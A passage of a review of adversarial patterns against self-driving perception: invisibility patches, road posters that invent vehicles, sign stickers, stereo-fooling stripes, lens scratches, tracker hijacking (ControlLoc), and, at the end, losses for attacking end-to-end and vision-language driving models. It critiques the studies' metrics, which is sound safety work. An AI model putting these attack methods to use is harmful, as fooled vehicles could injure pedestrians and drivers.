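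For the physical test, volunteers wore a printed patch 24 centimetres square. They stood 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres from a camera, facing it or turned 30 degrees to either side, with 20 trials for each of the nine combinations. The patch worked better at 1 and 1.5 metres than at 0.5, and most consistently when the person faced the camera. Yan and colleagues count 1.5 metres as long range, which may be fair for a surveillance camera in a corridor, but a car at 50 km/h covers that distance in about a tenth of a second. To brake in time, the car has to detect a pedestrian from tens of metres away. At 30 metres the patch would fill only 1/400 as many pixels as at 1.5 metres in the same camera, so the 180 trials are no evidence that it would still work at that distance.

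### Invented objects

An attacker usually has to attach something to a vehicle to hide it, but a pattern on the road is enough to make a detector report a vehicle that isn't there. For *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, a paper from the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Wang, He and colleagues computed posters that have this effect when laid flat on the road. They attacked BEVDet, BEVDet4D and BEVFormer, three detectors that convert camera images into a top-down map of the surroundings and place objects on it. They built each detector with two different image networks, for a total of six targets.

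Several of the same researchers had already done this with a poster called AdvPoster, whose pixels they optimised directly. It worked well, but it looked like abstract art, and each search produced a single poster that engineers could train a detector to ignore. The new method, AdvRoad, makes posters that look like asphalt. The team cropped more than 2,000 pictures of road surface from drone photographs and used them to train a generative adversarial network. During training, the generator had to produce pictures that passed for road and triggered the detector. The program then freezes the generator and searches its output for the poster that works best in a particular scene.

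For the digital test, the team took 1,000 frames from nuScenes, a collection of recorded street scenes, and pasted a poster of 2 by 4 metres at two places in each, 7 to 10 metres in front of or behind the car. They counted an attack as successful if the detector reported an object whose centre lay within a set distance of the poster's centre. With a tolerance of 2 metres, the success rates in percent were:

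| Detector and image network | Bare road | Random poster | Photo of a vehicle | AdvRoad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BEVDet, ResNet-50 | 1.5 | 8.0 | 30.4 | 62.6 |
| BEVDet, Swin-T | 1.2 | 1.7 | 25.7 | 60.2 |
| BEVDet4D, ResNet-50 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 45.1 | 49.1 |
| BEVDet4D, Swin-T | 1.2 | 1.4 | 23.4 | 39.1 |
| BEVFormer, ResNet-50 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 6.3 | 44.5 |
| BEVFormer, Swin-T | 1.5 | 1.5 | 20.9 | 37.3 |

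Surprisingly, the flat photographs of vehicles, which contained no computed pattern, still produced a ghost vehicle in up to 45 percent of attempts. Compared with the photographs, computed posters raised the rate by 4 percentage points against BEVDet4D with ResNet-50 and by 38 points against BEVFormer with the same image network.

AdvRoad succeeds less often than its predecessor, AdvPoster, which reached success rates of 91 percent on BEVDet and 82.6 percent on BEVFormer. But AdvRoad is better camouflaged and more resistant to a simple countermeasure. After the team trained the detectors further on images that contained the posters, AdvPoster succeeded less than 2 percent of the time and AdvRoad still about 20 percent. Wang and colleagues measure camouflage with a computed score of how much two images differ visually, and AdvRoad does better on it than a random poster or a photograph. This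 score does not show whether a driver would overlook a poster with the footprint of a car.

Two choices make the digital rates look high. The second stage tailors each poster to the same frame in which the team tests it, and without that stage the rate on BEVDet drops from 62.6 to 23.4 percent. An attacker would have to photograph the site first and hope it still looked similar during the attack. The team also counted every detection with a confidence above 0.1. A car's software may well use a higher threshold and discard some of these false detections.

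For an outdoor test, the team mounted a camera on a test platform, trained a detector for that camera and printed a poster on banner fabric. The detector reported a false object in 170 of 344 cases in sunlight (49 percent), in 78 of 276 in shade (28 percent) and in 57 of 292 indoors (20 percent). Wrinkling the poster or covering part of it left the rate above 40 percent. The cases are presumably video frames, since there are so many of them. The team gives no matching count for a blank or random poster. It notes that driving software is likely to treat an object that appears in only one or two frames as noise. The same percentage could therefore result from a false object that flickers harmlessly or from one that lasts for many frames in a row and is dangerous.

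### Wrong labels

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt et al., 2018) describes the best-known attack on road signs, in which printed stickers made a network misread signs. The press had covered the attack the year before. Fortune published Morris's *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars* (2017), and Digital Trends, citing Car and Driver, reported that the stickers could confuse cameras used by "most" autonomous vehicles. That claim went well beyond the experiment, which targeted visual classification, as the paper's title indicates. A car's software first has to find the sign, and it usually sees the sign in many frames as the car approaches.

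D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, tested whether patches that look like ordinary pictures still work when printed and stuck on a stop sign. They used a QCar, a small laboratory vehicle, running a compact version of YOLOv5 onboard. To match the detector's training images to the QCar's camera, they pasted photographs of German road signs into scenes it had recorded and reproduced its lens distortion. The three patches came from a generative adversarial network and started from pictures of a peacock, a dog and a bear. The team optimized them on a larger version of YOLOv5 trained on the same images, so the attacker knew a great deal about the target.

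The vehicle and the sign both stood still. For each combination of patch, size, position on the sign and distance, the team recorded the detector's confidence in the stop sign for 15 seconds and took the average. They did the same with plain white and black squares, 225 combinations in all. These are the results for the largest size, averaged over three positions:

| Distance | Confidence without patch | White square | Black square | Peacock | Dog | Bear |
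| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.270 | −0.232 | −0.359 | −0.323 | −0.358 |
| 0.38 m | 0.71 | −0.243 | −0.264 | −0.293 | −0.307 | −0.301 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | −0.132 | −0.079 | −0.035 | −0.147 | −0.142 |
| 0.60 m | 0.79 | −0.060 | −0.146 | −0.092 | −0.041 | −0.106 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.088 | −0.019 | −0.013 | −0.010 | −0.004 |

At 30 centimetres, the peacock patch lowered the average confidence from 0.78 to 0.42, below a typical threshold of 0.5. Most of that drop came from covering part of the sign, because a blank square alone lowered the confidence by 0.23 to 0.27. At 60 centimetres the black square lowered it more than any computed patch did, and at 90 centimetres the patches had practically no effect. Smaller patches stopped working at shorter distances. The smallest lowered the confidence by 0.13 to 0.22 at 30 centimetres, but by less than 0.04 at 38. The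 medium ones still worked at 38 centimetres but had lost nearly all their effect at 45.

The patches probably lost their effect with distance because they covered fewer pixels. The largest patch filled about 14 percent of the camera image at 30 centimetres. At three times that distance, it is a third as wide and a third as high, so it fills about 1.6 percent. A real car has to recognise a stop sign while the sign is still small in the image, and at that size these patches had no measurable effect.

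D'Urso and colleagues also recorded only the confidence for "stop", so a lower value may mean that the detector was close to missing the sign or labeling it as something else. The laser-triggered patches of *L-HAWK* are better evidence that a pattern can change an object's label, since they did so in a physical test.

### Wrong distances

Stereo software calculates distance from disparity, the shift in a point's position between the left and right images. The software first warps the images so that a point in the left image lies on the same row in the right one, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains. It then takes a small window around a pixel in the left image, slides it along that row in the right image and calculates the mismatch at each shift. It takes the shift with the lowest mismatch as the disparity.

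On a surface with distinctive details, the mismatch has one clear minimum. On stripes, such as the picket fence described earlier, it has a minimum for every repetition, and small inaccuracies determine which is lowest. The edge of a picket may fall in the middle of a pixel in the left image but between two pixels in the right, so that the true match is slightly off and the neighbouring picket happens to fit better. The warping is never perfect either, which can have the same effect. The resulting error grows with distance. Choosing the neighbouring picket shifts a fence 7 metres away by less than 2 metres, but it places a fence 20 metres away at 16.7 or 25 metres.

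In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) show that an attacker can use simple repeating patterns to finely control how far away a real obstacle appears to a stereo camera. They trace the weakness to the cameras' calibration and the way they sample a scene in pixels. They tested two conventional matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo with lidar, and two commercial stereo cameras, the ZED2 and Intel's RealSense D435. With the ZED2, the largest shifts made obstacles appear 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. An attacker would also need to know how often such shifts occur.

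*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes a driving test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. A perception system behind the car registered part of it as closer than it was. Half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework, and in simulation the attack worked at speeds up to 40 km/h.

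A checkerboard is a borderline case of an adversarial pattern, because someone chose it to cause an error but the attack doesn't require searching through a network's gradients. Rampazzi stresses that the same error can happen without an attacker, and for that reason she regards it as a safety problem.

The Florida results also conflict with those of Xing and colleagues, who found that plain repetition on a small patch barely changed the estimate. The University of Florida states that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. The two teams tested different networks, which may explain the whole difference. Another possible explanation is that a patch pasted into two digital images can look identical in both, so the true match wins the tie, whereas real cameras make the true match slightly imperfect. It no longer seems safe to assume that repetition alone has little effect.

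A wrong distance would matter less if the software flagged it as uncertain. rusdtp.ru's *Как простой узор может обмануть систему беспилотного автомобиля*, a Russian article based on a report by Earth.com, states that the algorithm can remain highly confident when the distance is wrong. This account is second-hand, and the university's announcement doesn't mention the point, but it makes sense. If confidence measures how well the chosen window fits, the wrong stripe scores about as well as the right one. A measure that compared the best match with the runner-up would show low confidence, because the two are nearly equal on stripes. The high confidence is therefore probably a result of what the software measures, and if the system passes on only the first kind of score, the planner gets no warning that the distance may be wrong.

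A car with a single forward camera can't use disparity to measure distance, so a network estimates it from visual cues such as outlines, shading and the place where an object touches the road. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) disturb these cues with a scratch on the lens or its protective cover. The scratch scatters a bright, compact light into a streak across the image. Without such a light, the image looks normal. At night, the light can come from the headlights of the vehicle whose distance the network is estimating, so the streak follows that vehicle from frame to frame.

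Any worn lens can produce streaks, but the attacker computes the scratch's geometry so that the streak shifts the distance estimate in a chosen direction. Because the attacker can't adjust a scratch once it is made, the program averages its effect over a sequence of frames in which vehicles appear in roughly the same part of the image. The program needs only the outputs of a substitute network and approximate data about the camera. On nuScenes, the scratches made vehicles appear up to 32 percent closer or 36 percent farther away, so a car at 20 metres could seem to be at 13.6 or 27.2 metres. In physical tests with scratched acrylic and glass covers, He and colleagues also found errors well above the normal fluctuation.

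A repeating pattern in a street can affect every stereo camera that passes it, but anyone who looks at the street can find it. A scratch on a car's camera affects only that car, wherever it goes, and looks like wear. The attacker needs unattended access to the camera once, and the attack then depends on other people's headlights.

### Why the percentages can't be ranked

These researchers measured quite different things:

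| Study | What they measured | Main figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yan and colleagues | Detector's remaining mAP on patched photographs | 6.2 of 100 (YOLOv5) |
| Wang and colleagues | Share of poster positions with a false object within 2 metres | 62.6 percent (BEVDet) |
| D’Urso and colleagues | Average drop in confidence over 15 seconds | 0.36 at 30 centimetres |
| Bhupathiraju and colleagues | Largest shift of an obstacle, in metres | 20 metres farther |
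| He and colleagues | Largest shift of a vehicle, relative to its distance | 36 percent farther |

A low number means a strong attack in the first row but a weak one in the others. That is easy to correct for, but differences in how success is defined are harder, because a small change in the definition can change a result a lot. On BEVDet with ResNet-50, AdvRoad succeeded in 62.6 percent of attempts when the false object could be up to 2 metres from the poster's centre. For the same posters in the same frames, the rate was 42.7 percent with a tolerance of 1 metre and 23.3 percent with half a metre. The stop-sign test has no success rate, and any rate calculated from it would depend on the confidence threshold chosen. An average confidence of 0.42 counts as a missed sign if the threshold is 0.5 and as a detected one if it is 0.4.

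Even the same method gets different scores from different teams. Zhu and colleagues tested the patch method of Thys and colleagues on YOLOv5 and measured an mAP of 25.2. Yan and colleagues measured 13.4, also on YOLOv5. The scores differ because the two teams used different photographs and starting points, not because the method had become twice as strong. In Zhu and colleagues' test, the detector scored only 58.9 with a plain grey patch, while Yan and colleagues defined the starting point as 100.

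A maximum distance error can come from a single unlucky frame. Printed patches by Cheng and colleagues caused an average error of more than 6 metres in real driving video, according to He and colleagues. An average error of that size may well be more dangerous than a 20-metre shift that hardly ever occurs.

Comparisons within one study are safer if the study includes a control. Wang's photographs and D'Urso's blank squares are controls that show how much effect an attacker can get without computing a pattern. Yan and colleagues compare TriPatch with five other attacks but not with a plain patch, so part of the drop from 100 to 6.2 may come from covering a person's chest.

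## When a perception error becomes a driving error

The argument that adversarial patterns endanger traffic has five premises. A network makes an error in a frame. The error lasts long enough for the rest of the software to accept it. No other sensor corrects it. The planner acts on it, by braking for nothing or failing to brake. Nothing else, such as an attentive driver or an empty road, prevents the harm.

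All five premises have to hold for a crash to happen, so a crash can be unlikely even if each premise is likely. If each premise held in 80% of the cases where the earlier ones held, all five would hold in about a third of cases (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The experiments described so far support the premise about single frames well, at least when the attacker has the network's weights, but most of them don't test the others.

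### How long an error has to last

Suppose a car drives at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian 30 metres away. It covers 13.9 metres a second, so a camera that records 20 frames a second captures about 43 frames before the car reaches her. The tracker accepts a new object after three detections in a row. Suppose also that the pattern on her coat has the same probability of hiding her in each frame, independently of all other frames.

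If the pattern works in 90 percent of frames, the chance that the detector finds her in all of any three given frames is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. A run of three can start at 41 places in the sequence, and the chance that at least one occurs is a little under 4 percent. The pattern therefore keeps her off the tracker's list for the whole approach about 96 percent of the time. If it works in 50 percent of frames, the chance of detection in all of any three given frames rises to one in eight, and the pattern keeps her off the list for the whole approach only about 3 percent of the time.

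This estimate slightly overstates the car's chance of avoiding her, because it counts a detection in the last metre as soon enough. With hard braking on a dry road (8 m/s²), the car needs 12 metres to stop, so the tracker has to accept her in the first 18 metres, or about 26 frames. The pattern that works half the time therefore succeeds in about 13 percent of approaches instead of 3.

Real frames also aren't independent of each other. The car moves 70 centimetres between frames, and the light, angle and print stay almost the same, so a pattern that worked in one frame will probably work in the next. In the extreme case, the weather determines whether the pattern works in every frame of an approach or in none. A pattern that works in half of all frames then succeeds in half of all approaches, compared with 3 percent if frames were independent. One that works in 90 percent of frames succeeds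 in 90 percent of approaches, compared with 96 percent. An engineer therefore can't predict how often a pattern will succeed per approach from the average per frame alone.

The distance at which detection fails also matters. Suppose two patterns each hide a pedestrian in half of the frames. If the first hides her only until the car is 15 metres away, the tracker accepts her three frames later, with about 13 metres left, which is barely enough to stop. If the second hides her only in the last 15 metres, the car has probably been braking for some time by then.

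Outdoor tests show that a patch's effect can vary widely with distance. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues, who are not the team behind the road posters, printed three published patches and recorded how often each hid a stop sign from the kind of network its inventors had attacked. RP₂ hid the sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres, in 24 percent at 10 to 15 metres and in 10 percent at 5 to 10 metres. FTE was weakest at middle distances, hiding the sign in 3 percent of frames at 15 to 20 metres. The strong effect of RP₂ at a distance seems to contradict the laboratory test in which naturalistic patches stopped working as the camera moved away. RP₂ may work better at a distance because a small, distant sign has a lower confidence score even without a patch.

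A tracker that already follows an object is harder to deceive because it deletes the object only after a set number of missed frames in a row, and a single detection resets the count. *ControlLoc*, a 2025 security conference paper by Ma, Wang and colleagues, cites earlier work showing that an attack on the detector alone would have to succeed in at least 98 percent of 60 consecutive frames to significantly affect the whole perception system. At 50 km/h and 20 frames a second, a car travels 42 metres in 60 frames.

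### Moving an object instead of hiding it

ControlLoc gets around this requirement by exploiting the tracker's memory. A tracker typically matches a new box to an object it already follows by checking how much the box overlaps the object's predicted position. If the required overlap, measured as intersection over union, is 0.3, two boxes of equal height, each 100 pixels wide, still match when one is shifted sideways by about 54 pixels. The tracker can therefore match a false box to the real car even when the box is more than half its width away.

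For a frame or so, the pattern suppresses the car's true box and creates a false one of similar shape, as far to one side as the overlap rule allows. The tracker matches the false box to the car and estimates that the car is moving sideways. In the next few frames the pattern hides the car altogether, so the tracker relies on its own prediction and keeps shifting the car's estimated position in that direction. When the pattern disappears, the detector finds the real car again, but its box is now too far from the predicted position to match. The software treats the real car as a new object, which must be detected several times before it counts. Meanwhile, the old track keeps drifting until the tracker deletes it, so the error lasts much longer than the few frames of the attack.

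An attacker can make a car blocking the lane seem to move out of it, so that the automated vehicle hits the car. They can also make a car parked at the roadside seem to move into the lane, so that the automated vehicle brakes unnecessarily.

The program that searches for such a pattern must raise the score of one false box, lower the scores of neighbouring boxes and control the false box's position, and these goals conflict. When Ma and colleagues combined them in a single weighted loss, improving one made another worse. Their program therefore switches between them, working on the scores until only the false box survives and then adjusting that box's position. It needs the detector's weights, but the only information it needs about the tracker is the conditions under which the tracker matches boxes to objects.

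On recorded street scenes, ControlLoc averaged a 98.1 percent success rate across four detectors and four trackers, and needed 2.8 frames. A trial succeeded if, at the end of the attack, the tracker could no longer match the real object's box to anything it was following. That is a failure of the whole camera system, not just the detector, but it isn't yet a driving error.

For the physical test, Ma and colleagues needed a pattern that changes from frame to frame, which a printed sheet can't do. They put it in a few frames of an ordinary advertisement, played the advertisement on a screen at the back of a car, and filmed the screen from an approaching vehicle. They ran the films through the detector and tracker of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Across 360 films, with varied backgrounds, angles and light, the attack succeeded 79 percent of the time. The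 rate was 87 percent under cloud, 77 percent in sun and 73 percent at night. An older hijacking method, which the team rebuilt for comparison, never succeeded.

To find out what the vehicle would do, they ran Apollo's full software in a driving simulator. They fed in the false movement they had measured in the physical test, rather than having the simulated camera film a pattern. Apollo hit the obstacle in 72.1 percent of the runs in which the other car seemed to leave the lane, and stopped needlessly in 82.9 percent of those in which it seemed to enter it. (The paper's abstract gives 96.3 percent for the needless stops and doesn't explain the difference.) Without the false movement, Apollo made neither mistake.

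The set-up suggests that these simulated rates cover only cases where the hijack has already worked. If so, they have to be multiplied by the physical success rates, 70.5 percent for moving a car out of the lane and 87 percent for moving one in. This gives roughly 51 percent for a collision and 72 percent for a needless stop. Both are still high, and they cover three of the five premises at once. They apply when the attacker has the detector's weights and the vehicle relies on its camera.

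Speed affected the two attacks differently. At 10 km/h, the tracker often recovered from the error before the automated vehicle reached the car in its lane. Needless stops became rarer at high speed, because the vehicle could pass the parked car before the imaginary one had moved far enough into the automated vehicle's path.

### Four cars that were on sale

Attackers can study Apollo's detector just as researchers do, but carmakers don't publish their networks. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether patches computed on public networks would work on cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024. To protect the manufacturers, they say only that the four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One of the cars recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs, and one recognised both.

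The team chose RP₂, FTE and a third attack, SIB, because their inventors had shown that the attacks could hide signs from networks they weren't computed for. They computed each attack on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and tried the printed results on every kind of sign that each car recognised. They drove past each of the 30 resulting combinations three times.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the patch never worked. In the other two, it worked all three times. Both successes hid a stop sign from the same car, which recognised every patched speed-limit sign. The overall success rate was 6.7 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent that the original papers had reported for transfer between networks, but this low figure understates the risk to drivers of the one car that was fooled. FTE, whose inventors had described a success against an unnamed commercial car, failed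 in every combination. But the RP₂ patch that succeeded every time on one car had transferred in fewer than 20 percent of cases in its original paper.

With only three runs each, some of the 28 combinations may not be complete failures, because a patch that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing all three. It is very unlikely that most of them work that often, though, because far more than two would then have shown some effect. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure is hard to accept because it counts all sales of five brands, of which they tested four, and assumes that one model represents everything a brand sells.

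While investigating the failures, the team found that some cars keep signs in memory after they disappear from view. They showed a stationary car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still reacted as if the sign were there. A tracker typically drops a lost object within about three seconds, but these systems kept the sign until the car had passed its position, however long that took.

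Such a memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. To hide a sign, the patch must work during every stretch of the approach that is long enough for the system to notice and store it. If the approach has *m* such stretches and the attack succeeds in them with probabilities *p*₁ to *pₘ*, then

chance of hiding a sign = *p*₁ · *p*₂ · … · *pₘ*

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) · (1 − *p*₂) · … · (1 − *pₘ*)

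If an attack has a 0.5 probability of success in each of five stretches, the attacker hides a sign 3 percent of the time and fakes one 97 percent of the time. A conventional success rate, averaged over all frames, would be 50 percent for both. The formulas treat the stretches as independent, which is the same weakness as in the coin-toss example above, but they allow the probability to vary with distance.

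Wang and colleagues applied a version of the hiding formula to their outdoor measurements of patched stop signs, averaging over several speeds and over memories that need between 0.05 and 1 second to store a sign:

| Attack | Tested on | Frames in which it hid the sign | Estimated success against a system with memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RP₂ | Network type it was designed for | 56.8% | 6.6% |
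| SIB | Network type it was designed for | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | Network type it was designed for | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| RP₂ | Six other networks | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | Six other networks | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | Six other networks | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP₂'s estimate drops so far on its own type of network because the estimate is a product, so the worst stretch affects it most. The attack is almost perfect at a distance but poor at 5 to 10 metres, where the system detects the sign after all. The estimates are much higher for fake signs, with SIB's version reaching 87.6 percent on its own type of network and 64.2 percent on the six others.

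Memory can't be the whole reason the patches failed on the real cars. The one car without a memory resisted all six patches it faced, and the one car that the patches fooled has a memory. Poor transfer from the public networks to the manufacturers' own probably explains much of the result. The slow speed of the test may also have helped the cars. For safety, the team drove at 5 miles an hour in an empty rooftop car park, so an approach of 50 metres took 22 seconds. At 30 miles an hour it would take less than 4, and a car with a memory would have far fewer chances to detect the sign and remember it. The test is worth repeating at normal speed on a closed track.

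The team also counted an attack as successful if the dashboard display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. The test therefore concerns a real product, but it does not measure the effect on braking.

### When other sensors contradict the camera

A printed pattern changes the colours of a surface but hardly changes its shape, and lidar measures shape. If a patch on a pedestrian's coat hides her from the camera, the laser pulses still return from a person-sized object. This is a strong argument for sensor fusion as a safeguard against simple printed patterns.

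How much a second sensor helps depends on what the software does when the sensors disagree. Suppose a patch hides a pedestrian from the camera in 80 percent of cases, and the lidar software independently misses her in 5 percent. If the car accepts an object that either sensor reports, it misses her in 0.8 × 0.05 = 4 percent of cases. If it requires both to agree, it detects her in only 0.2 × 0.95 = 19 percent of cases and misses her in 81 percent, slightly more than with the camera alone. The second rule works better for objects that don't exist, because it rejects a false object when a road poster fools only the camera, while the first rule lets the poster stop the car. No simple rule protects against both errors, so engineers have to give one sensor more weight than another in particular situations.

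Ma and colleagues tested a simulated attack on Apollo, which can combine the finished results from camera and lidar. The attack still succeeded in 76.8 percent of runs when the camera was the main sensor. When lidar was the main sensor, the system could often correct the error, but they don't report how often.

If a network merges camera and lidar data before it identifies any objects, there may be no separate lidar result to fall back on. Such a network has learned how much weight to give each sensor from ordinary traffic, where cameras and lidar rarely disagree in the way an attacker would make them disagree. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies on attacks against the perception of automated vehicles, lists one in which Cheng and colleagues disturbed fusion systems through the camera alone.

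An attacker can also try to deceive both sensors with one object. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that uses a solid object instead of a flat picture. A program can change the object's shape to alter both how it looks and where the laser pulses bounce off it. The two sensors then no longer fail independently, which undermines the multiplication above. But according to the review, this is a white-box attack. Khan and colleagues list tests on recorded scenes and in two simulators, one of them Apollo's.

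Only 7 of the 48 studies in the review attack systems that use fusion, and some of those disturb only one sensor. Sixteen propose defences that rely on several sensors, often without testing whether the fusion software would detect the attack. Only 15 include real-world tests. Khan and colleagues conclude that researchers have too readily assumed that redundancy brings security. The numbers support that criticism, but they don't show that fusion is weak, because a component that few people have attacked may be either fragile or robust.

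Khan and Hasan (2026), two of the three reviewers, then carried out an attack of their own in *Cross-Modal Phantom*. It aims to make the camera and lidar detect the same nonexistent object. An infrared laser would project a figure for the camera, and a second device would inject false signals into the lidar, so that both sensors would place a pedestrian or a car at the same spot. The fusion software would then have no contradiction to resolve.

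The two researchers edited existing recordings instead of building either device. They took 400 scenes from KITTI, a public collection of street recordings with camera and lidar data, and inserted a pedestrian 20 to 40 metres ahead in half of them and a car in the other half. Each false object consisted of a patch in the image and a matching cluster of lidar points. The object-detection software identified the false object, with the right class and a confidence above 0.5, in 342 of the 400 scenes (85.5 percent). It identified 176 of the 200 cars and 166 of the 200 pedestrians.

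This result shows less than it seems to, because Khan and Hasan took the inserted objects from other KITTI scenes. The software therefore received something close to real data from a real pedestrian, which a working detector should report as a pedestrian. Their own review describes PointPillars, the network at the core of their software, as a lidar algorithm, yet they report no comparison in which they falsified only one sensor. Nobody can tell, then, whether the agreement with the camera made any difference or whether the lidar points would have been enough.

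The simulation also leaves out the hard part of the attack. The review lists several obstacles. Automotive cameras have filters that block most infrared light, a strong laser can saturate the sensor instead of drawing a figure on it, and lidar accepts a false pulse only if it arrives at the right moment. The attacker would also have to keep both signals aligned to within tens of milliseconds while the car moves. The simulation indicates that if someone could produce convincing false data in both sensors at once, this software would probably accept it. It provides no evidence that a printed pattern could produce such data.

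### What the planner does with a false object

A planner doesn't have to react to every object on its list. It may slow the car without stopping it, or the object may vanish before the car's speed has changed noticeably. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, whose taxonomy separates model-level errors from system-level failures, cite a study in which many attacks that fooled a network had no effect on the driving. The designers of those attacks had mostly ignored the physical properties of a vehicle, such as how fast it can brake or steer and where its cameras are.

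The taxonomy traces each attack from what the attacker changes in the environment, through the network's input and its wrong output, to the vehicle's visible behaviour. The team's search found 9,748 papers. Filtering by journal and conference left 1,125, from which three reviewers selected 21 that study attacks all the way to a system-level failure. These counts don't show how often attacks affect a vehicle's driving, because the broad keyword search returned many irrelevant papers and the team was looking for papers about system-level failures. The selected papers do show that such failures are possible, as with the dirt-like road patches described earlier.

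*Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by part of the same group, shows where an attack can fail. The researchers tried to stop a simulated car with printed T-shirts. They started with a picture of a red camellia, a flower whose colour and outline resemble a stop sign, and used a program to adjust it until the detector YOLOv5 tended to detect a stop sign in it. On test images, the adjusted flower worked in 33 percent of cases and the ordinary flower in fewer than 1 percent.

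They then put the shirts on pedestrians in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, at a junction from which they had removed the stop sign. The car was controlled by SimLingo, an agent that has no separate perception system and interprets camera images with a language model. They couldn't repeat the test with another agent because, of the 27 they had available, only SimLingo obeyed stop signs properly.

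One person in a patched shirt never stopped the car. The patch was too small, as the team confirmed by enlarging the pedestrian until the flower was as big as a stop sign, at which point the car did stop. So they divided the flower between two people, who stood so that the halves lined up from the camera's viewpoint. This didn't stop the car either. It stopped only when the two walked along the pavement at about its own speed and so stayed in view for longer. The table gives the number of full stops in 10 runs:

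| Print on the shirts | One person, standing or walking | Two people standing | Two people walking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary flower | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Flower with computed pattern | 0 | 0 | 5 |

According to the researchers, walking made a difference because it kept the flower in the picture for longer. The agent repeatedly reported a stop sign, so the car was already slow when it reached the junction. If walking made no difference, a gap as large as 5 stops against none would arise by chance only about 3 percent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts.

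They are much weaker evidence for the computed pattern. By the same test, a gap as large as 5 against 3 would arise by chance about 65 percent of the time if the pattern had no effect beyond that of the flower. The gap between the patched and the plain shirts, 5 against 1, could also easily be luck (14 percent). The agent also reported stop signs more often, relative to pedestrians, with the ordinary flower than with the computed one. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary flower can be enough. Much of the effect may therefore come from a red, roughly round shape near a junction, which isn't an adversarial pattern. The agent sometimes reported stop signs there even when no pedestrians were present.

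Needless braking is the more plausible result of a pattern, though a collision with an undetected obstacle would be more serious. An attacker who wants a car to brake has to keep a false object on the car's list of detected objects only until the brakes engage, which took half a second in the University of Florida's test with a projected checkerboard. Causing a collision requires keeping a real object off the list until it is too late to stop. The traffic-sign study found the same asymmetry in a system with memory.

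### Drivers, luck and the record of real incidents

A dangerous manoeuvre often ends without a crash. A car that misses a stop sign hits another vehicle only if one is crossing, and a car that brakes for an object that isn't there gets hit from behind only if someone is following too closely. No experiment described here measures how often such manoeuvres would cause crashes on ordinary roads.

In a Level 2 car, the driver is supposed to catch the error. How well this works depends on how soon the error becomes obvious. Suppose the car is again travelling at 50 km/h, and the driver realises 30 metres before the pedestrian that it isn't going to brake. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, the car covers 21 metres before braking begins. Braking at 8 m/s² over the remaining 9 metres slows it to about 24 km/h at impact. A driver who realises this 5 metres earlier can just stop in time. In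 a Level 3 car, the driver may not be looking at the road.

A record of attacks on public roads would test the whole chain from pattern to driving error at once, but research papers are a poor place to look for one. Khan and colleagues selected peer-reviewed studies of attack methods, so their review covers what researchers have tried rather than what criminals have done. They mention 617 crashes of automated vehicles reported to the American road safety authority between July 2021 and May 2024, but only as background, and the figure is not a count of attacks.

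These studies therefore can't establish whether anyone has used an adversarial pattern maliciously in traffic, or how often. Crash reports might not either, because if a patch hid a pedestrian, the vehicle's log would show a missed detection, which also happens without an attack. Investigators would have to find the pattern at the scene or in the camera recording, then run the recording through the same software with and without the pattern. A low number of confirmed cases would be reassuring only if someone routinely made that comparison.

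## Patterns against driving models that learn end to end or read text

Some newer systems drive with an end-to-end planner, which is a network, or several networks trained together, that takes in camera images and outputs a trajectory, a list of positions for the car over the next few seconds. An attacker who has the weights can optimise a pattern directly for its effect on that trajectory. In a modular car, by contrast, hiding a pedestrian from the detector leads to dangerous driving only if the error carries through the separate tracker, fusion software and planner.

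The loss is therefore different. To hide a pedestrian, a program lowers the detector's confidence score for her. Against an end-to-end planner, it can use a loss calculated from the planned positions (*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ), where *x*ₜ is the distance ahead at time *t* and *y*ₜ the distance to the side. Raising the average of *x*ₜ makes the car drive faster towards whatever is in front of it, and raising the average of |*y*ₜ| pushes it out of its lane. The attacker doesn't need to know whether the network has overlooked an object, or which one.

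A vision-language driving model joins an image network to a language model. It can describe the scene and recommend an action in words, and some of these models output a trajectory as well. The advice to accelerate has no single score, because the model can phrase it in many ways. With the weights, a program can choose one target sentence and raise the probability of each of its words in turn:

*L* = −Σ log *P*(next target word | image, previous target words)

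An attack without access to the model's weights can compare the meaning of the model's answer with that of the target sentence, and keep the changes to the pattern that bring the two closer.

### DERAIL: changing which path wins

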